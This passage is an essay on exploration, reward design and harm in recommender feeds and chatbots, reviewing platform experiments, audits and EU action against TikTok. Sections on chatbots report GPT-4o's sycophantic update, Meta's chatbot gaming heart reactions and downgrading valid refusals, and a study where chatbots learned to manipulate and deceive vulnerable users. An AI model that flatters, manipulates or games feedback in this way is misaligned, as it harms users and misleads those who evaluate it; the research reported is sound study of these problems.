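of its value. Cutting creators from 70% to 10% keeps a seventh of the posts, and a 19% loss of completions then implies an α of about 9.2. The size of the catalogue doesn't appear in the formula, so under this model a platform can't avoid the loss by growing. Under other assumptions the loss shrinks as the catalogue grows, though sometimes very slowly, and the data can't show which assumption is right.

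The formula predicts a 32% loss of completions for the smallest group, but the actual loss was 41.8%. The formula was more accurate in a separate experiment that hid a random 10% of the whole catalogue from each viewer. There it predicted a 1.1% fall in completions, and the measured fall was 0.9%, give or take 0.7 points.

In a test of two policies, both groups suffer this loss, so most of it cancels when the operator compares them. It doesn't cancel if a small catalogue affects the two policies differently, which seems likely for exploration because one good new video is worth more when there are few others. Keeping the loss of completions below 5% would require each group to contain about 62% of viewers and creators, which is impossible with two separate groups.

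Creators were affected too. Those whose posts could reach only 10% of viewers received 32% less viewing time for their new posts than creators whose posts could reach 70%, and they submitted 2.4% fewer posts. Creators whose posts could reach only 2% of viewers submitted 3.6% fewer. A feed that gives new posts less exposure may therefore end up with fewer of them, and a test that divides only users into groups would not reveal this.

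### What new content is worth at Pinterest

Gudmundsson and colleagues use a long-running experiment in which one group of users sees only items that existed before it began. Another group also sees new items, but the system removes an equal number of items at random so that both groups have the same number to choose from. They report that exploring new content caused a short-term loss, which the increase in retention later outweighed.

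Gudmundsson and colleagues mostly report how much the gain from new content grew, without giving its size. The gain in successful sessions was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. If new content had added 1% to successful sessions in North America in 2024, it would have added 1.24% in 2025. They do give a size for shopping sessions, which new content raised by 18.5%. They describe this as 5.3 times the gain in other sessions in North America and 8.3 times the gain elsewhere. If the 18.5% applies to both comparisons, the other gains were about 3.5% and 2.2%.

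This experiment measures the value of having new content, not the value of exploring more. Even a service that never deliberately explored would probably lose users if its catalogue stopped changing, and some new items would reach users because they resemble older ones. The growth between 2024 and 2025 could also come from better uploads.

For everyday decisions, Pinterest uses ordinary A/B tests with a measure that responds faster, the number of positive responses to "under-explored" items. An item is under-explored if it has too few positive responses for its value to be predictable but hasn't performed so poorly that the system has stopped exploring it. Some information still leaks between the groups, but Gudmundsson and colleagues say the effect is minimal and would make the improvement look smaller than it is.

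They also report that the number of successful content providers, defined as those whose share of engagement exceeds a threshold, rose by 99% in a year. This suggests that attention spread to more providers. However, the figure compares two years rather than randomised groups, so other changes at Pinterest may have contributed.

### How the system picks an uncertain item

To decide which new items to promote, Pinterest uses a version of the Neural Linear Bandit, which Google had earlier used in its exploration experiments. A ranking network turns each combination of user and item into a list of numbers, φ, and uses it to predict the user's response. The Neural Linear Bandit keeps this list and treats the last step of the prediction as a linear regression, because the uncertainty of a linear regression is easy to calculate. In Pinterest's version, each item's score is

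predicted response + α × √(φᵀH⁻¹φ),

where H is the sum of φφᵀ over past showings, plus a small constant on its diagonal. The second term is a margin for uncertainty based on the features of the user and the item, as in Li and colleagues' version of upper confidence bound. Google's version uses Thompson sampling instead.

For example, suppose φ only records a video's type, with a 1 for that type and a 0 for every other. The margin is then about α divided by the square root of the number of times that type has been shown. A new video gets a margin of about 0.01α if its type has been shown 10,000 times, and about 0.1α if its type has been shown 100 times. Pinterest also has a simpler rule that counts only how often the item itself has been shown, so every new item starts with the same margin. On one part of the site, the simpler rule raised positive responses to under-explored items by 3.1%,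 and the Neural Linear Bandit added another 5.3%.

The method measures familiarity using features the network learned for predicting engagement, so an extreme dieting clip may count as familiar if people respond to it as they do to ordinary cooking videos.

Other changes contributed more than either exploration rule. Better features in the ranking model raised responses to under-explored items by 18.5%, and a separate pool of promising new items raised them by 16.9%. Gudmundsson and colleagues argue that a model that predicts new items more accurately needs less deliberate exploration. Better predictions make it easier to show new items to people who will like them, but don't necessarily reduce the number of people who see new items. Since 2024, Pinterest's changes have together increased impressions of new content by 350%, to 4.5 times the earlier number. With the same increase, new videos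 in the imaginary feed would cause 1,125 cases of harm a day instead of 250. Pinterest removes low-quality and policy-violating items before it explores, so its actual risk may be much lower, but the paper doesn't measure harm.

### When more use is not a benefit

These experiments are good evidence that exploration can help people find things they like and help new creators find an audience. Reducing it can therefore hurt both groups, and doesn't necessarily make a feed safer. The established videos in the imaginary feed cause 100 harms a day, and a feed that never explores will keep showing them. New videos could replace the harmful ones, but only if the system selects for something that distinguishes harmful videos from safer ones.

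None of the live experiments tested that. Their main outcomes were engagement, sessions and return visits, which the platforms have a commercial interest in raising. Employees of Google, Pinterest and Snap ran the tests on their own companies' services, and outsiders can't check the results without the data. The findings may still be right, and some are unflattering, such as Snap's evidence that a standard testing method makes its own feed worse. But companies choose which experiments to publish, and they may never publish one in which exploration drove people away.

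Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, study a "sleep reminder" campaign that a short-video platform ran to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration, in which the campaign showed users content the system would not normally have recommended, users turned out to want it, and the system learned to recommend more of it. Engagement can be a misleading measure, because the campaign would have looked like a success if judged only by use of the platform.

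## Experiments that measured outcomes the reward left out

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people want to see the posts that a feed selects for engagement. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. Participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

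The algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as reposts, replies and lingering on a post for two minutes. The table gives the differences between its choices and the chronological ones in standard deviations. If the measure is normally distributed, a difference of 0.47 means that a random post from the ranked feed is angrier than one from the chronological feed 63% of the time.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
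|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more than the chronological ones, so the algorithm would have passed a guardrail based on average satisfaction. The problem appears only in the political posts, which people wanted less even though the algorithm had picked them for engagement.

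These effects probably came from exploiting a flawed reward rather than from exploration. Milli and colleagues could not tell which posts, if any, Twitter was showing in order to learn about them. But it is clear why a ranking based on replies and reposts would favour angry posts, and not clear why exploration would.

Milli and colleagues also tried a remedy on the same data. For each person, they kept the ten of about 20 posts that the person had most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and political hostility than the algorithm's, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Posts attacking the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. When they broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, they avoided most of this problem.

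The comparison probably makes the remedy look better than it would be in practice. People rated each post and reported how it made them feel in the same sitting, so a post that annoyed them would score badly on both questions. GPT-4's labels gave similar results for the content of the posts, but they can't show how readers felt. A working feed would also have to predict people's answers before showing them the posts.

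### Replies as a misleading reward

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the cause of the misalignment. In September and October 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and had a language model label each post with the values it expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and rule conformity. They compared each person's ranking of these values with the values the algorithm promoted. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

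Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's selection from those posts correlated negatively with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

People's likes and reposts correlated positively with their values (0.22 to 0.41). Their replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to posts to argue with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagements, but Epstein and colleagues note that X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, if every other engagement counted the same as a like, replies would account for about two thirds of the total. A user who argues with posts she dislikes could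 therefore unknowingly cause X to show her more of them.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had labelled data on 961 engagements by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. If they are right, exploration can't fix the problem, because more data on replies would only give X a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

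### Effects that remain after switching back

Both studies took a snapshot of each feed, so neither could measure lasting effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could measure them because they assigned feeds at random. According to Nature Asia, they gave 4,965 active American users of X either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023.

People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more engaged, and their political opinions shifted. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, according to a passage quoted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving people from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, according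 to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, says this is because people kept following the accounts they had started to follow under the algorithm. The experiment found no effect on which party people said they identified with.

Whether a change of political opinion counts as harm depends on one's politics, and the researchers did not separate exploration from ordinary ranking. The asymmetry still matters for safety, because conservative algorithms treat the baseline as a safe state the system can always return to, and in this experiment returning to the chronological feed did not remove the effect.

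In 2020, researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a roughly chronological feed for three months and, as Milli and colleagues note, found no significant effect on political polarisation. We can infer little from that result about what happened when those users first got the algorithm, which may already have changed their views.

### A chatbot that agreed too much

Chatbots can also learn from their users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update led the model to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

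OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Because the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, OpenAI had to weigh this vague objection against the good results, and it decided to release the update.

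The small live test was a form of exploration that exposed few people. Most of the exposure came afterwards, when OpenAI acted on the result. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A larger test with the same measurements would have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over qualitative warnings even when the live test looks good, and that it has started adding sycophancy tests to the process. Its account is unusually candid, but it includes no effect sizes or estimate of how many people followed bad advice.

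### What a heart can teach a model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a similar experiment at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, to any response, and they do so for about one response in 1,000. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of the chatbot to balance helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, varying only the weight on predicted Love reactions.

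In a live test, users were randomly assigned to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a model trained on the judgements of expert annotators.

| Measure | No weight on Love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
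| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart when a conversation ends, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned this pattern and began saying goodbye too early. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

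The early goodbyes are a fairly harmless case of exploiting a flawed reward, but the effect on refusals is more serious. Users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing a request, even when refusing is right. Someone who asks for a dangerously strict diet, for example, may well give a heart to a cheerful meal plan and not to a refusal. The Love model learned to give lower scores to valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, but safety scores still fell in both versions.

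The training also penalised the chatbot for departing too far from the original model. As with the feeds discussed earlier, a limit on total change doesn't determine which behaviour changes.

Before any of this training, the Love model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues suggest using the model to block releases that would lower that rate. However, an operator can predict the recorded reward this well and still know nothing about the outcomes it leaves out. The ten versions had not been optimised for Love reactions, so the correlation might be weaker among versions that had been.

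The paper says that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that gain scored 16% lower on helpfulness. The smaller gain of 9.7% may be due to chance. Its confidence interval, 0.7% to 18.7%, was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although the researchers randomised users, who can each send many prompts. If this clustering increases the variance by more than about 17%, the gain is no longer statistically significant.

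Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they correlate with retention. A user whose heart ratio on the first day is ten percentage points higher has 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But a 28% increase in Love reactions from a base of 0.1% is only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds by only about 0.02%, assuming the ratio is the share of responses that receive a heart.

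### Harm to a small group

The live test at Meta recorded an average over all users, which can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly.

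A properly working contextual bandit behaves this way because it learns which action earns a reward from which kind of user. Exploration may lead the system to try a manipulative reply, but the system repeats the reply because it earns more reward. The simulation shows that this behaviour can arise without a malicious designer, but it doesn't measure how often real chatbots do this, because the researchers chose which simulated users were vulnerable and how they would respond.

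Harm to a small share of users is hard to detect in an ordinary live test. Suppose a policy makes 2% of users worse off by 0.4 standard deviations on some measure of well-being and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by 0.008 standard deviations, and detecting that with 80% power takes about 245,000 people in each group. If the company knew in advance which users were vulnerable, it would need only 98 of them in each group, and it could find all 196 among about 9,800 users. But it may have no record of who is vulnerable, and keeping one might be wrong.

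### Putting burden into the reward

Health apps most closely resemble the clinical trials that bandit theory started from. Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. It comes with an electric toothbrush that records how they brush. Before each morning and evening brushing, a bandit algorithm decides whether to send a message, which might give feedback on earlier brushing or offer the chance to win a gift for a charity.

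The designers had data from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), participants in that study received no messages, so the designers could not estimate the effect of sending one from those data alone. They also drew on experts in oral and behavioural health.

Too many messages annoy people, who may then ignore the app or delete it. The designers therefore subtracted a penalty for burden from the reward. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a message adds 12 seconds of brushing on average, and the penalty is 5 seconds for every message already sent that week. The first message is then worth 12 seconds, the second 7, the third 2 and the fourth −3, so the system stops after three. With a penalty of 1 second, it would send 12 of the 14 possible messages.

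The penalty lets the algorithm account for a harm that brushing data don't capture. This simplified version counts messages but doesn't measure annoyance, so the designers have to decide beforehand how many seconds of brushing to deduct for each extra message. If they set the penalty too low, the algorithm will send too many messages and record a high reward for doing so.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how the team introduced the algorithm gradually. They ran a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023 and began the main trial of 70 people that autumn. About five people joined every two weeks, and each took part for 70 days. The gradual start limited how many people a fault could affect before someone noticed it. The team also built an automatic system to monitor whether the algorithm was working as planned.

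*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the algorithm as a version of Thompson sampling, so some of the messages were exploratory. Unlike in the cases from X, OpenAI and Meta, exploration itself can cause the burden here. The worst likely result of one extra message is mild annoyance, which makes this a much easier case than a feed with 100 unvetted videos. The trial was too small to rule out rarer problems. Even if none of the 70 participants had suffered a particular harm, its true rate could still have been as high as 4%.

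### What surveys and quality ratings catch

Feed operators have no device that measures users' health directly, so they survey users or rate the content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what platforms have learned from these methods. The paper came out of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff of seven large platforms, and also draws on leaked Facebook documents. Many of its claims come from unnamed companies, and outsiders can't check them.

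Five of the seven platforms already surveyed users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Because few people get a survey, platforms train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and use the predictions to rank posts. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding such predictions to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. In another Facebook test, using a model that predicted which posts people would dislike reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10% and raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3%.

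The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If answers follow a normal distribution, keeping the better half of the posts would raise the average answer by 0.8 standard deviations with perfect predictions, but by only 0.16 with a correlation of 0.2. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the feed using people's actual answers, so their result shows the most that such a survey could achieve with those 20 posts.

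Surveys about specific experiences detect changes better than surveys about life in general. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general well-being did not change. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a major ranking change and found no difference in well-being either. If half of the respondents had the old ranking, the survey could have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a large average effect is unlikely. The survey could still have missed serious harm to a few people.

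Cunningham and colleagues also note that a feed full of dieting videos could seriously affect someone with an eating disorder. They point to work at YouTube that measured how much unhealthy content the most exposed 5% of users watched, instead of the average across all users. Such a guardrail can detect harm concentrated in a small group, which an average would hide, provided the platform can recognise the content.

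A quality rating is a score that a paid reviewer or a classifier can give a post or video, and it doesn't depend on the viewer. An operator can therefore get the rating before anyone sees the item, whereas surveys and complaints arrive only afterward. For new videos, a quality rating may be the only one of these signals available in time to guide exploration. However, a classifier learns from older content and may be least reliable on something new.

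Quality ratings seem to help in practice. When Facebook and Instagram moved people to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues point out that both companies' ordinary ranking already included quality ratings. Removing the algorithm also removed these ratings, so a chronological feed isn't automatically the safe choice.

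### Turning the survey into a reward

Two papers from 2026 show how companies now use survey answers in training. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes EASQ, a method that trains a short-video app's ranking on questionnaire answers. In a seven-day live test, more people said they were satisfied, fewer said they were dissatisfied, and people spent more time in the app. A single week can't establish lasting value to users, though the paper presents these results as evidence of it.

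The questionnaire was also no longer an independent check, because the system had been learning to raise its scores. The operator therefore needs another measure to test whether the answers still reflect how satisfied people are.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) addresses bias in these satisfaction data. It reports a seven-day test of its method, UAME, on two groups, each with 5% of the main feed's traffic, one of which was used to compare UAME directly with EASQ. Every metric improved. But the "user satisfaction metrics" were retention, time in the app, watch time, number of videos viewed, and actions such as likes and comments, which all measure engagement or return visits. They can show that UAME made people watch more, but not that it corrected the bias.

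*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) proposes a more cautious use of surveys. Since surveys produce far less data than clicks, the platform could leave them out of the ranking and use them to check past changes to the feed. If changes that raised engagement also raised people's survey answers, engagement is probably a reasonable guide for that kind of content. If engagement and survey answers moved in opposite directions, the platform should rely on engagement less. This keeps the survey independent of the ranking, but the platform still has to assume that the next change will resemble earlier ones.

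### Who does not answer

A survey covers only the people who reply. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that recommends news to regular readers and sends them weekly surveys. Its designers kept the surveys short, with one question per topic, but still got very few answers. They are considering paying people to respond.

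Buttons such as "show me less of this" have a similar problem. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few percent of users use them. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden. Low use of a control therefore doesn't mean people are happy with what they have. A random survey at least reaches people who never use these buttons, though they may not answer it.

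People who leave the service distort the result most. Suppose that under the old policy 10% of users are dissatisfied and all of them stay. A new policy raises the figure to 15%, but half of the dissatisfied users quit before the survey arrives. Out of every 200 users, 185 remain, and 15 of those, or 8.1%, are dissatisfied. If everyone who remains answers, the survey would show dissatisfaction falling from 10% to 8.1% when it actually rose to 15%. An operator can avoid this by counting everyone who was there at the start and treating those who left as dissatisfied.

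Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. Several platforms found that people respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, hardly anyone gives less than a four. Former Facebook employees say that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may be sensible, but a question chosen to agree with an existing measure is unlikely to reveal harms that the measure misses.

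### Results that come after the decision

According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after a test of one or two weeks. Some effects take much longer to appear and can change direction. Facebook once removed several quality ratings, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but had recovered after three months and then rose above that of the comparison group.

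In both cases, a short test would have favoured the worse content. The services eventually lost or gained usage, which companies record continuously. Harm to health or relationships may take as long to develop, but an operator who measures it by survey gets far less data.

The usual solution is a holdback, in which a small random group stays on the old system for six to twelve months or longer after everyone else has moved. This can measure slow effects without making other users wait for the new feature. However, most people then receive the new system before anyone knows its long-term effects, and Facebook's experiment took between a month and two years to reveal the loss. An operator that expects a slow harm could instead limit the new system to a small group until the results are in, but this would delay any benefit to everyone else.

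## Audits of deployed feeds and what regulators require

Only a platform can run a holdback, and outsiders learn the result only if the platform publishes it. To find out what a feed shows people, researchers, campaigners and regulators mostly ask users to donate their viewing histories, or they create test accounts, make them behave in a chosen way and record what the feed recommends.

Donated viewing histories show what real people saw, but the people who volunteer them may not be typical. Test accounts let an auditor change one behaviour at a time and pose as a child without exposing a real one. They can show that a feed recommends dangerous videos, but not how those videos affect viewers, because no person is watching. Neither method reveals propensities, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which recommendations were exploration.

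### Sorting TikTok videos into "explore" and "exploit"

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tried to identify exploration in users' feeds. European law lets people request the data a company holds on them, and 347 TikTok users had requested theirs and donated it. The researchers studied the first 1,000 videos shown to each of the 220 users who had seen at least that many.

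They labelled a video "exploit" if it passed any of seven tests that linked it to the user's past. These tests check whether

- the video has the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos,
- it shares a hashtag or a creator with one of those 50 that the user liked or watched to the end, or
- it shares a hashtag with any earlier video that she marked as a favourite or whose creator she followed.

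The researchers labelled all the other videos "explore". For comparison, they ran five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities. They also shuffled the real users' videos among those users.

| Feed | Videos labelled "exploit" |
|---|---|
| Real users | a little over 50% |
| Automated accounts | 31% |
| Real users' videos, shuffled | 20% |

The shuffled feeds contain no personalisation, so their 20% is due to chance. Vombatkere and colleagues allow for this by concluding that TikTok exploits users' interests in 30% to 50% of recommendations. If every personalised video passes a test and 20% of the others pass by chance, an overall pass rate of 50% means that 37.5% of the videos are personalised.

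"Explore" is a leftover category covering the remaining 50% to 70%, and not everything in it is exploration. It includes videos that TikTok shows to nearly everyone because they are popular, and videos it picks because similar users enjoyed them, if these share no hashtag with the user's history. A greedy system would show both kinds. The method can also label exploration as "exploit", as it would if TikTok tried out a new dieting clip on people who had watched dieting clips before. With propensities, an analyst could at least separate the videos that TikTok picked partly by chance from those its ranking made almost certain. Vombatkere and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth. For comparison, the videos that Kuaishou deliberately inserted at random made up less than 1% of showings.

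A second check in the paper is weaker evidence that TikTok targeted the "exploit" videos than the researchers suggest, because handing out videos at random would produce a similar result. The researchers placed each video in every other user's history and counted how often it kept its label. On average, "exploit" videos kept theirs in 17% of the other histories and "explore" videos in 92%. If TikTok handed out videos at random and each had a 20% chance of matching any user's history, "exploit" videos would keep their label 20% of the time and "explore" videos 80%.

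The paper also compares 40 users with highly personalised feeds and 40 with the least personalised ones. The first group liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. Videos from accounts they followed made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. The groups differed less in how much of each video they watched, at 93% and 84%. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation. This result follows partly from how they label videos, because liking a video makes later videos with the same hashtag count as "exploit". They also cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, which used more than 100 automated accounts and found that watch time alone strongly affected recommendations.

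Auditors also can't examine every video in donated histories. The full data set covered 4.9 million videos, but researchers could get descriptions of only 4.1 million because the rest had been deleted or belonged to accounts that had since become private. If TikTok had removed some of them as harmful, an auditor would lack descriptions of the videos most relevant to measuring harm.

Audit findings can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that their results reproduced poorly. Test accounts that liked videos at random received a wide range of topics at first, and strong exploitation began only after about 1,000 videos. In the data donated to Vombatkere and colleagues, the share of "exploit" videos had levelled off after about 100. The 2025 paper suggests that TikTok may have begun to explore more with new users, but the comparison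 can't confirm this because the test accounts behaved differently from the donors.

### A simulated 13-year-old on YouTube

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, uses test accounts to check whether YouTube recommends harmful videos about eating to a girl who has begun to watch videos about dieting. CCDH first ran the test in 2024 and repeated it in 2026 with simulated 13-year-olds in the US, the UK and the EU.

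Eastern Eye's *A year after UK online safety rules* describes the British test, in which an account watched ten videos about dieting and body image. Researchers then examined the next 100 videos that YouTube's "Up Next" panel suggested. They classed about 10% as harmful, such as videos promoting very low-calorie diets or "thinspiration", which presents extreme thinness as a goal. A similar test in 2024 found 25%. None of the harmful videos in the new test triggered YouTube's panels directing viewers to sources of help.

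CCDH's 2026 report, *Up Next*, puts the overall share of harmful recommendations at one in nine, according to CCDH's page *What I Wish I’d Never Seen*. MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) reports that CCDH's figure for 2024 was one in three. The older figure matches CCDH's first American test, which covered 1,000 recommendations. CBS News reported that researchers classed 344 of them as harmful.

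The improvement is probably real, but the British numbers alone are weak evidence for it. Ten harmful videos out of 100 are consistent with a true rate between 5% and 18%. If the 2024 test also used 100 recommendations, and each recommendation were independent, chance would rarely produce a drop from 25% to 10%. But they were all made to one account with one short history. If this doubled the variance, the drop would be barely statistically significant.

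The tests also can't show whether regulation caused the improvement. CCDH found similar results for its American account, although the British and European laws don't apply in the United States. YouTube may have changed its system worldwide because of those laws or for other reasons.

Google, which owns YouTube, replied that it prohibits content that encourages eating disorders but allows stories of recovery. It found that the videos CCDH had identified broke its rules and removed them. This supports CCDH's judgement of those videos and means YouTube had been recommending content its own policy forbids. Removing the videos doesn't change how its recommendation system would treat similar ones.

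These recommendations look more like exploitation than exploration. CCDH's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024) found that the harmful eating disorder videos in the American test had an average of 388,000 views. A few very popular videos could account for much of that average, but YouTube evidently had plenty of data on many of them. It may still have been unsure about the new account's tastes, but the account had just watched ten videos on the topic, so recommending more was the obvious choice for any system that predicts viewing. A cap on showings of untested videos would have done little to protect this girl.

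The test also doesn't estimate how often real 13-year-olds see such videos, because most of them don't begin by watching ten videos about dieting. A second account that watched cooking videos would have shown how much of the harmful content depended on the first account's history.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission published its preliminary view that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more TikTok recommends similar content. The Commission considers this harmful when the repeated content concerns, for example, sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

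Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess the risks of their design, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did neither adequately. It found that TikTok's measures for varying the feed don't do enough to reduce repetition, and that the "not interested" button may fail because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' stated wishes (Society for Computers & Law, *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*).

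An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a feed gives each topic the share of slots that matches its share of viewing time in the last session, and a viewer watches each dieting clip for twice as long as any other video. If dieting clips start with 10% of her slots, the ratio of dieting clips to other videos doubles every session. Their share rises to 18% after one session, 31% after two and 78% after five. If she also presses "not interested" once per session, and each press cuts that ratio by a fifth, the ratio still grows by 60% per session, and dieting clips fill 54% of her feed after five sessions. Each press would have to halve the ratio to stop the growth.

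All of this is exploitation, because the feed has correctly learned what holds her attention and repeats it. Its reward rises throughout, so it would easily satisfy a conservative constraint, and more accurate off-policy estimates would only help it reach the same behavior sooner.

In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026), TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". The Commission's notice includes no figures on how many people end up in rabbit holes or how much their health suffers.

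TikTok can inspect the file, reply to the findings in writing and offer changes before the Commission decides the case. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had not yet fined TikTok. The investigation began in February 2024 and had already produced preliminary findings on researchers' access to public data, addictive design and the protection of minors.

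### Changing the reward, adding control and testing

The Commission gave four examples of changes TikTok could make to the feed. They work in different ways.

| Change | What it mainly alters |
|---|---|
| Stop using viewing time to recommend videos | The reward |
| Rely more on users' explicit preferences | The reward and user control |
| Make controls easier to find and use | User control |
| Test the algorithm regularly | What the company knows |

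The first change goes furthest. The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed* reports that a senior EU official admitted the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model. The effect of the change would depend on what replaced viewing time as a signal. TikTok also treats likes as a sign of interest, and someone with an eating disorder may like the clips that harm her. A feed that learned only from likes could lead her to the same videos, though perhaps more slowly, because people like far fewer videos than they watch.

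It also matters whether TikTok would stop using viewing time only as a reward or would stop using it as information about the user too. If it changed only the reward, the system could still infer from a user's viewing history that she was likely to press the like button on a dieting clip.

Stated preferences would help the viewer in the example if one press outweighed the extra seconds she spends on dieting clips, but she would have to recognise the problem and act on it. Infobae, citing Politico, reported that an unnamed Commission official said only 0.2% of TikTok users choose the feed without personalisation. As with Meta's hidden like counts, low use doesn't show that people prefer the default. TikTok could test whether they do by changing the default for some users at random.

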